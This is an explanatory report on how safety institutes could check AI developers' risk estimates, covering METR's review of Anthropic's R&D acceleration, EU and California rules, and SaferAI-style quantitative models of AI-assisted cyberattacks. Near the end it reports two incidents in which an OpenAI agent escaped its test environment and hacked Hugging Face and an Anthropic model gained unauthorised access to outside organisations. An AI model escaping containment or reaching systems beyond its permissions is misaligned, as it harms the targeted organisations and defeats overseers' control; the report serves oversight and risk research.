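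The NRC's colours are verbal levels too, but each one stands for a range. A finding is green if it adds less than 1e-6 a year to core damage frequency and red if it adds more than 1e-4. To check "low", an institute would have to persuade the developer to name a range or choose one itself. If it chose the range itself, a mismatch might only mean that it had chosen badly. It could not simply borrow a scale from another field. US intelligence agencies, for example, use "very unlikely" to mean 5 to 20 percent, and few people would call a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe a very low risk. The institute would also have to specify how severe the harm is, since "low risk" can describe a severe harm that is unlikely or a minor one that is likely.

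A change in a verbal risk level is easier to work with than the level itself. According to the same commentary, Anthropic revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous requests. An institute could calculate the risk added by the gap, as NRC analysts do for a broken generator. Suppose its model gives 0.002 successful attacks a year with the classifier working and 0.01 without it. The gap would then have added 0.008 × 11/12, or about 0.007 expected attacks. The institute could rank that against other safeguard failures without deciding what "low" means.

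For now, outsiders check verbal levels by reading the company's reasoning. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's February 2026 report, which rated the catastrophic risk from automated R&D by Claude Opus 4.6 or less capable models as "very low". The reviewers agreed with the rating but thought the report did not support it. Much of the case rested on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating from the report alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research.

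### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes close to requiring a PRA. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories must build scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, model the risk, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. But the estimate "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so a company can comply without producing a number. The chapter's examples range from a score of "moderate" to a matrix with percentages and damage in euros.

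Signatories report their estimates to the EU AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. The Office may therefore already hold the kind of figures missing from the companies' publications, which would give it a head start over the British and American institutes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less analysis and more disclosure. A developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The law does not require a probability either.

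SB 53 does put numbers on severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An institute that had to interpret "low catastrophic risk" could use this to define the harm, and would then only have to decide what likelihood counts as "low". The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This may give lawyers another reason to prefer words to numbers, since a number is easier to prove false than the word "low".

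### METR's check on Anthropic

No outsider seems to have challenged a developer's estimate with a full risk model. The closest case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR is not a public body, but it partners with UK AISI and gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from the companies it assesses (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press), though it does accept free use of their models.

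METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. It had internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's own list of what it had, which also includes forecasts of a future model's metrics and analyses of how much AI sped up the work. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

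The public part of the calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen from March 2024 until then. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains how METR could include models that Anthropic never released, by dating them from the day most employees could use them. Including them mattered because, as Mowshowitz points out, the public models alone could also fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

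The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR added other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its scores indicated, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

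METR combined these results with evidence it could not publish, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees had said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

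Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where the redactions mattered, and it published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. Bot Mutiny's summary of the table lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

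A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), directly challenged a developer estimate. Anthropic had said in the public version of its August report that AI assistance sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", and that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early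 warning threshold in July.

Anthropic's statement was consistent with its own indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR complained that the public could not tell whether the value was 1.97 or 1.2. The October figure of about two does not refute the statement either. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) makes clear that this figure covers acceleration from every cause, while Anthropic was describing the effect of AI. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, it speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.8.

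Anthropic did not dispute the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. Brinsa reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

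METR's check was more than a rerun because the team chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions. But nearly all the inputs came from Anthropic, so any error in the company's benchmark scores would have carried over into METR's figure.

The figure also measures pace rather than harm. METR disputed Anthropic's account of the acceleration but agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. A reference model could use the doubling as one risk factor. For example, if software companies used to have twelve months to fix a type of weakness before AI models could exploit it, they might now have six. The rest of the model would have to estimate how much harm losing those six months would cause.

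## Building a reference model for an AI risk, step by step

SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes probably the most developed procedure for building a quantitative model of harm from AI. The steps are to choose scenarios, split each one into risk factors, estimate the factors without AI, choose indicators of AI capability, estimate how the factors change with the indicators, and combine the estimates into a total. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) follows these steps to model nine kinds of cyberattack.

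Each model's total is the expected economic damage per year, in dollars. Cyberattacks can also injure people or ruin reputations, but a single unit makes the scenarios easier to compare.

### Choosing the scenarios

A misuse scenario needs an actor, a target and a method. Murray and colleagues took all three from existing sources where they could, so that other modellers could repeat the exercise. The actors come from the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, which runs from amateurs to the most capable states. The targets come from American and British lists of critical infrastructure, and the methods come from a study of real incidents in which attackers tried to use AI.

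Lists like these give about 560 combinations, far too many to model. The team kept scenarios that had been common in the past, that the actor could realistically carry out, and in which AI would probably help. They then removed near-duplicates and revised the list several times with four cybersecurity experts. Nine scenarios remained:

| Actor | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small or medium-sized organisation | Phishing and altered invoices |
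| One to three criminals | Organisation with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion |
| One to three criminals | Small or medium-sized company | Stealing login details to sell |
| Criminal syndicate | Bank or online business | Overloading a service with traffic |
| Criminal syndicate | Small company | Ransomware |
| Criminal syndicate | Large company | Ransomware |
| Leading cyber institution | Small infrastructure operator | Sabotage |
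| Leading cyber institution | Large infrastructure operator | Sabotage |
| Top-tier state | Government or defence body | Espionage |

In the two ransomware scenarios, the attackers copy and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. These scenarios form a pair, as do the two sabotage scenarios, so that the team could see whether AI helps attackers move up to larger and better defended targets.

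The team picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so the average result across the nine would probably exaggerate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole. The list also leans towards attacks that have happened before. The method paper argues that this is acceptable for a model that looks only a year ahead, because entirely new kinds of attack are likely to be a small part of the risk in that time.

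### Splitting a scenario into risk factors

Each model multiplies four risk factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

In an invented ransomware scenario, 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year. Two percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That gives 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $4 million of damage a year.

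AI may raise the first factor by attracting people who would not otherwise have tried an attack, and the second by letting existing attackers work faster. Merging the two factors into a total number of attacks would hide this difference.

The chance of success needs the most detail. Murray and colleagues divide it using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. A model includes a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. In the invented scenario, suppose attackers get into the network 20 percent of the time, spread through it 25 percent of the time once inside, and encrypt the data 40 percent of the time after that. The chance of success is then 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 2 percent.

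Some preparatory steps, such as researching the target, can hardly fail, but attackers can do them well or badly. The models often set the chance of success for these steps at 100 percent and count any improvement from AI in the later steps.

A tactic can contain several techniques, which the modellers join with AND and OR as in a fault tree. They also use CHOICE, for an attacker who can try only one technique. Suppose there are two ways into a network and each works 10 percent of the time. An attacker who can try both gets in 19 percent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), while one who has to choose gets in 10 percent of the time.

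Deciding how finely to divide a step takes judgement. Narrow questions are easier for experts to answer, and a detailed model shows which step holds attackers back. But a list of specific techniques will always miss some, whereas an expert who estimates the chance of getting in by any means can allow for unlisted techniques. Experts who estimate very small steps may also picture different attacks, so the product of their estimates may not describe any real attack. For the most capable actors, whose methods are varied and often unknown, the team mostly stayed at the level of tactics.

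Unlike a SPAR model, which represents one plant, none of these models represents a particular victim. Murray and colleagues considered drawing a tree for a typical company network, but decided against it because one network could not represent a whole class of companies and there was too little data at that level of detail.

### Setting the baseline

The baseline is the risk when attackers make no or negligible use of AI. Murray and colleagues estimated it from news reports, police and government statistics, case studies and figures from security companies. A specialist in the relevant kind of attack then reviewed each model.

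SaferAI tested whether such reviews catch mistakes by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasoning behind them. The reviewer who received the model objected to all three. The test used only one reviewer and one model, but a safety institute could easily repeat it with more of both.

Most of the statistics covered the two or three years before the study, when few attackers used AI and the available models were weak. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5 percent of the tasks in Cybench, one of the tests the team later used as an indicator. An institute starting now could not use the latest crime figures as a baseline, because they already include AI-assisted attacks. It would have to use older figures and adjust them for changes unrelated to AI, such as better defences. Scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control have no such baseline,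 because the harm cannot happen without AI.

### Choosing indicators

Nobody can observe how much a new AI model improves criminals' chances of success until criminals have used it, so the modeller needs an indicator to measure beforehand. The method paper prefers benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because anyone can run them cheaply on each new model. Uplift trials give more direct evidence, but they are expensive and their results apply to a model that may soon be out of date.

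Murray and colleagues looked at about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. They wanted realistic tasks that the best models could not yet solve, that people could rank by difficulty, and that did not need another AI model to mark the answers. Most of the benchmarks failed, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions. The team used two:

- Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The team ranked them by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.
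- BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies paid researchers to find. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, merged the rankings, and had an expert check part of the result.

They then linked each risk factor to one of the benchmarks and picked five tasks from each, spread from easy to hard. Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people, although several of the scenarios start with a deceptive email.

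### Estimating the effect of AI

No dataset shows how a benchmark score translates into successful crimes, so the modellers ask experts. For each of the five tasks, the experts estimate the value of the risk factor, assuming that the task is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve and that criminals have full access to the model. Their estimates give five points on a curve relating capability to the risk factor. When a new model appears, an institute can run the benchmark and read the risk factor off the curve without consulting the experts again.

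Murray and colleagues used a form of expert elicitation called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). For each question, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the truth lies between the two limits. Letting experts set their own limits is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons in a workshop, and then answer again. Skilled forecasters led the discussion in this study.

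The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Each expert still had to give 50 sets of estimates, because the model had ten factors, each estimated at five levels of capability. The team had already saved some work by leaving out steps at which attackers succeed at least 85 percent of the time without AI, since AI could not raise their success rate much.

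For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model in place of the experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, such as a professional who tests companies' defences by attacking them. As each persona, the model analysed the benchmark task, made an estimate, and checked for over- or underconfidence before giving a final answer. The team used a single round because a second one did not noticeably improve the estimates. A human expert then checked all the values for implausible ones. A public body checking Anthropic's figures would probably want to use another company's model for this.

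In the invented scenario, suppose that the experts' estimates for a new AI model come to the following:

| Risk factor | Baseline | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 100 | 130 | 1.3 | 22% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 35% |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 | 8% |
| Expected harm per year | $4 million | $12.9 million | 3.2 | 100% |

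Expected harm more than triples, although no single factor rises by more than half. The number of attempts almost doubles, from 1,000 to 1,950, and the number of successes rises from 20 to 58.5. Errors multiply in the same way, so if every ratio in the table were 20 percent too high, the total would be about twice what it should be.

The last column uses logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. The logarithms of the four ratios add up to the logarithm of 3.2, so each factor's share is its own logarithm divided by the total. Murray and colleagues divide the increase in their models in the same way. They describe the shares as Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for splitting a joint result fairly between contributors. The method reduces to this rule when the factors are multiplied together.

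### Combining the estimates

So far the example has used single numbers, but each expert gave a range, and the risk factors are connected. SaferAI represents the connections with a Bayesian network and accounts for the ranges with Monte Carlo sampling.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. An arrow from one quantity to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. In the cyber models, arrows lead from the benchmark scores at the top to the number of actors, the attempts, the individual steps of the attack and the harm, and from there to the total. When an analyst enters a new score, all of these quantities change.

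This structure deals with part of the problem of shared causes. Suppose an institute considers a new AI model equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers get through each of two steps 50 percent of the time with a strong model and 10 percent of the time with a weak one. Their chance of getting through both steps is then 25 percent with a strong model and 1 percent with a weak one, which averages 13 percent. A network gives this result because both steps depend on the same score. An analyst who multiplied the average for each step, 30 percent, would get 9 percent and underestimate the risk, because a model that is strong at one step is also strong at the other.

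The experts also estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one succeeded, so the modellers can multiply these probabilities even though the steps are not independent. The models leave out other connections. For example, a higher chance of success would probably attract more criminals, but the models don't include this effect.

Monte Carlo sampling means repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. First, the modellers fit a curve to each expert's answers, showing how likely that expert considers each possible value. The computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies them and records the result. Three draws for the invented scenario might look like this:

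| Draw | Actors | Attempts each | Chance of success | Harm per success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 12 | 2% | $180,000 | $5.2 million |
| 2 | 110 | 18 | 2.5% | $150,000 | $7.4 million |
| 3 | 160 | 14 | 4% | $300,000 | $26.9 million |

After thousands of draws, the analyst can calculate the average, the range containing the middle half of the results, or the share of results above $20 million. Each draw uses one expert's estimates for all the factors, because an expert who expects AI to help criminals in one way often expects it to help in others. Mixing experts within a draw would understate their disagreement about the total.

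Sampling also avoids the mistake of treating the most likely value as the average. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the cost of an attack, SaferAI uses a PERT distribution. Its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are the lowest and highest values and m is the most likely one. If an attack most likely costs $200,000 but could cost anything from $50,000 to $1.25 million, the mean is $350,000. If the $200,000 in the invented scenario were the most likely value in this range rather than the mean, the expected baseline harm would be $7 million a year instead of $4 million.

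The spread of the results shows only how unsure the experts are about the average yearly harm, so estimating how much worse than average a bad year could be would need a separate model.

### What the nine models showed

Murray and colleagues calculated each scenario at two levels of AI capability. One was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best models solved 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical model that could solve essentially all the tasks in both. AI has advanced a great deal since October 2025, so the second set of results is probably closer to the present.

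The ransomware scenario with small companies as targets is the only one that both the human experts and the language model estimated. The language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. Three of the four factors multiplied to get the total risk are quantities, so if all three were half as large, the total would be an eighth as large. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk than the language model did, in places more than ten times as large. If the same happened in the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

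The human experts' estimates varied most for quantities, and the variation grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. More than three quarters of the draws for the total were below the mean, because a minority of very high draws pulled it up. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a value with AI that was three times lower than the baseline, and may have overlooked the baseline.

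The language model's estimates had a different flaw. They sometimes implied less risk from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions stated that such a model could also solve all the easier ones.

AI at the October 2025 level raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. The language model's explanation was that AI could already write personalised emails and collect information about their recipients. This is plausible, but neither benchmark tests those skills, so the estimate depends less on measured capability than most of the others do.

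In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell below the baseline. One reason was that clumsy AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Another was the way the language model expressed uncertainty. The attack described earlier most likely costs $200,000, with a range up to $1.25 million and a mean of $350,000. If the language model raises the most likely cost to $210,000 but narrows the range to between $150,000 and $300,000, the mean falls by 39 percent to $215,000, even though the best guess has gone up. Murray and colleagues found narrowing of this kind in both scenarios. An institute should therefore compare the ranges as well as the best guesses before trusting any result in which AI lowers the risk.

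The estimated risk was well above the October 2025 level for an AI model that could solve all the benchmark tasks. The language model often explained the increase by a bottleneck. In the scenario of sabotage against a large infrastructure operator, its explanation was that current AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but a model able to solve the hardest tasks probably could.

AI increased risk mainly by bringing in more attackers in some scenarios, and by improving their chance of success or raising the damage in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor because, in the language model's estimates, the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure limited how often criminals could attack. Among the steps of an attack, AI tended to help most with getting in, running malicious code and achieving the final effect, but this varied a lot between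 scenarios.

The paired scenarios showed no clear pattern for larger targets. In the ransomware pair, AI increased the number of groups attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. In the sabotage pair, the number of actors grew faster for large operators, but successful attacks grew faster for small ones.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They published the figures so that other experts could identify which ones they disagree with.

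### What the EU AI Office has ordered

The EU AI Office is paying contractors to build risk models through the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender for "technical assistance for AI safety" (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032). The tender has six lots, worth about €9 million in total according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Five lots cover one risk each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. The sixth is for software and computing support to test AI agents.

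For each kind of risk, the contractors are to hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. They will also develop new evaluations that only the Commission will have, which should make it harder for developers to train their models to pass them. They will write a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments, so that different assessors follow the same steps. The Office can also order uplift studies and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get a model to do something harmful. Regular briefings on new models and incidents will supplement the Office's own monitoring.

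This seems to be the closest any of the three safety institutes has come to ordering a reference model. The Office wants the work for enforcing the AI Act. But the notice's short description does not specify whether the risk models must produce numbers, or who will update them after the contracts end.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the CBRN lot. The other members are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp will contribute threat modelling, weapons expertise and evaluation engineering as subcontractors. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the work will take three years. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is leading the work on sociotechnical risks with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit and others. That project began in January 2026 and runs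 to the end of 2028.

The winners of the lots on cyber offence, loss of control and agent testing do not seem to have publicised their contracts, and neither does the lead contractor on harmful manipulation. FAR.AI, however, has announced that it will do red-teaming for the manipulation lot as a subcontractor. The existing announcements, from early 2026, describe planned work rather than finished models. Outsiders may see little of the results even after the contractors deliver them, because the new evaluations have to stay private to be useful.

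Britain has bought something smaller, a review of UK AISI's risk assessment methods. A contract notice from DSIT (2025), the institute's parent department, shows that it hired SaferAI for the work in October 2025. The department did not invite competing bids, on the grounds that competition was absent for technical reasons. The American centre commissioned biological threat evaluations from SecureBio (2026) before the EU did.

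Few organisations do this work, so safety institutes may get their models and tests from the same people. Agreement between the British and European models of an attack would then be weaker evidence than it appeared, as is agreement between SPAR and the licensees' PRAs.

### What to standardise and what to adjust for each developer

Most of a misuse model doesn't depend on which company's AI the attackers use. The number of criminal groups, the quality of their victims' defences and the cost of a successful attack are the same whether the attackers use Anthropic's AI or OpenAI's. An institute could therefore build one model for each scenario and adapt it to each developer by changing a few inputs.

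Every developer should use the same scenarios, baseline data and definitions of the risk factors. Definitions are easy to overlook. Suppose a criminal sends a deceptive email to 1,000 companies and two of them fall for it. One analyst might count this as a single attempt with a 100 percent chance of success, and another as 1,000 attempts with a 0.2 percent chance. Either can be right if the other factors are defined to match, but an analyst who combined 1,000 attempts with a 100 percent chance of success would overestimate the harm by a factor of 500. Murray and colleagues faced this problem in their model of stolen login details. They solved it by treating the preparation of a campaign as certain to succeed and estimating the chance of success for each target.

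The curves that translate test results into risk factors should also be standard. Otherwise, a developer could get a lower risk estimate by choosing more optimistic experts.

Three kinds of input have to be specific to the developer: its model's capability, its safeguards, and how much people use the model.

Capability is the easiest of these for an institute to measure, because it can run the benchmarks itself if it has access to the model. The result may not match a single point on the curve, because AI models do not always solve tasks in order of difficulty. If a model solves the fourth task but fails the third, the analyst has to decide which point to use.

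In the SaferAI models, there are no safeguards and every attacker has full use of the AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by noting that determined attackers can still get around leading models' safeguards. They suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. In the invented scenario, full access raises the expected harm by $8.9 million, from $4 million to $12.9 million. A model whose safeguards keep out three quarters of attackers would therefore add about $2.2 million, while another developer's equally capable model that keeps out only half would add $4.4 million.

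Both figures assume that attackers who fail to get access have no AI. But they may turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. If such a model already raises the expected harm to $10 million, the new model can add at most $2.9 million, even with no safeguards. The institute should estimate once what these alternatives can do and use that estimate for every developer. A company making its own estimate would have a reason to exaggerate what attackers could already do without its model.

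The scale of use affects how many attackers an AI system reaches. A free chatbot is available to nearly every criminal in the scenario, while one restricted to vetted customers may reach very few. Scale matters even more when the AI system itself causes the harm, because the estimate then depends on the number of runs instead of the number of actors and attempts. If one run in ten million fails badly, a developer whose agents run a million times a day should expect about 37 such failures a year, and one with ten million runs a day should expect 365.

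## Getting the inputs under developers' access terms

A safety institute can fill in much of a misuse model from records that no AI company controls. The numbers that distinguish one company's AI from another's are harder to get, because usually only the company has them. Whether the company shares them depends on the access terms, which are the laws, contracts and informal understandings that determine what an outsider may see, use and publish.

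| Input | Use in the model | Likely holder | Available without the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and crime data | Baseline risk | Police, insurers, security companies | Yes |
| Threat intelligence | Number of actors and their skills | Intelligence agencies, security companies, developers | Mostly |
| Capability results with full elicitation | How much AI helps at each step | Developer, testers with deep access | Partly, after release |
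| Safeguard performance | Share of attackers who get unrestricted help | Developer, outside testers | Partly, after release |
| Number and type of users | Share of attackers who use the AI | Developer | No |
| Misuse logs | Number of attempts | Developer | No |
| Internal deployment and security | Harm by the AI itself, theft of the model | Developer | No |

Governments probably know more than developers about who might attempt an attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and paths to harm, and that government evaluators can draw on national security knowledge. To estimate how many groups are trying to make a biological weapon, a developer has to guess from public cases, whereas an intelligence agency may be watching some of those groups. But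 an institute that relies on secret figures may be unable to publish its result, or even to show the developer where their estimates differ.

Developers have some threat intelligence because they can see people trying to misuse their systems. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that developers increasingly publish reports about it. These reports are a poor substitute for misuse logs because a modeller needs a count of all cases, and the company chooses which ones to describe.

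Capability results need full elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a determined attacker could get from an AI model. Testers improve the prompts, give the model tools, train it further on the task and get around its safeguards. An outsider can do some of this with a released product. But the product may refuse a dangerous task that the underlying model could do, so the tester can't learn whether the model is capable of it. A developer can solve this by supplying a version without safeguards. Even so, the UK institute admitted at the time that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have found the most a motivated attacker could achieve.

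An institute can test an open-weight model without asking anyone, since it can download the model, remove the safeguards and train it further. But nobody has complete usage data for open-weight models, because people run copies on their own computers.

### How a missing input widens the range

In the invented ransomware scenario, a new AI model adds $8.9 million a year to expected harm if every attacker has unrestricted use of it. In practice, only some attackers will choose this company's model, and only some of those will get past its safeguards. If the other attackers have no AI, the added harm is $8.9 million multiplied by both shares. The table gives the result for an institute that knows both shares fairly well, only one of them, or neither.

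| What the institute has | Attackers who choose this model | Those who get past its safeguards | Added harm per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data and safeguard tests | 40–50% | 20–30% | $0.7–1.3 million | 1.9 |
| Safeguard tests only | 10–100% | 20–30% | $0.2–2.7 million | 15 |
| Usage data only | 40–50% | 5–100% | $0.2–4.5 million | 25 |
| Neither | 10–100% | 5–100% | $0.04–8.9 million | 200 |

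With both inputs, the institute could object to a developer's estimate of $100,000 a year in added harm, but with neither it could not object to any figure between about $45,000 and $8.9 million. These ranges are somewhat too wide because they combine the lowest values together and the highest values together. Monte Carlo sampling would narrow them, since the two shares are rarely extreme at once, but losing an input would still widen them a great deal.

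When an institute cannot get an input, the simplest substitute is a pessimistic value. SaferAI's models assume no safeguards, which in this example gives a maximum harm of $4.5 million if the institute has usage data. If that much harm is tolerable, nobody needs the safeguard tests. If it isn't, the developer has a reason to share test results that would lower the figure. The SPAR rule that both relief valves must open gave licensees a similar reason to produce a better analysis.

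Other substitutes are weaker. Surveys and download counts give a rough idea of how many people use a chatbot, but not how many of them are criminals. Court cases reveal some of the misuse that logs would contain, but only where the police caught someone. For internal deployment, an outsider has little information beyond what the company publishes and what emerges after an accident.

### The EU's legal powers

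The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the strongest claim on developers' data. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a provider. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model, and Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could begin using these powers on August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

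The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the Office two grounds for evaluating a model. It can check whether a provider is complying with the Act, if the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient, or it can investigate systemic risks. The second ground suits a reference model better because the Office does not have to suspect the provider of breaking a rule. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating a model. Before asking for access, it can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards, which might be enough to settle a single risk factor.

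The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to everything the provider's own employees can use. The provider must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, so full elicitation should be possible. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of its tests, which would help keep the Office's new evaluations private.

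On paper, the Office can obtain nearly every developer-held input in the table. Article 92 covers capability and safeguards, but the Office would have to use Article 91 to get usage figures and misuse logs. A provider could object that the Office does not need so much information to judge compliance.

So far the Office seems to have used only Article 91. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Providers whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the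 questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The Office has also asked about two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Some legal experts doubt that the Act applies to these cases.

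In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. The question about risk assessments is the most useful for a reference model, because an honest answer would be a revised developer estimate. By December 6 the Commission was assessing the replies, and it could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

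The Commission can back its questions with a serious threat. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But officials also have to know what to ask about. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

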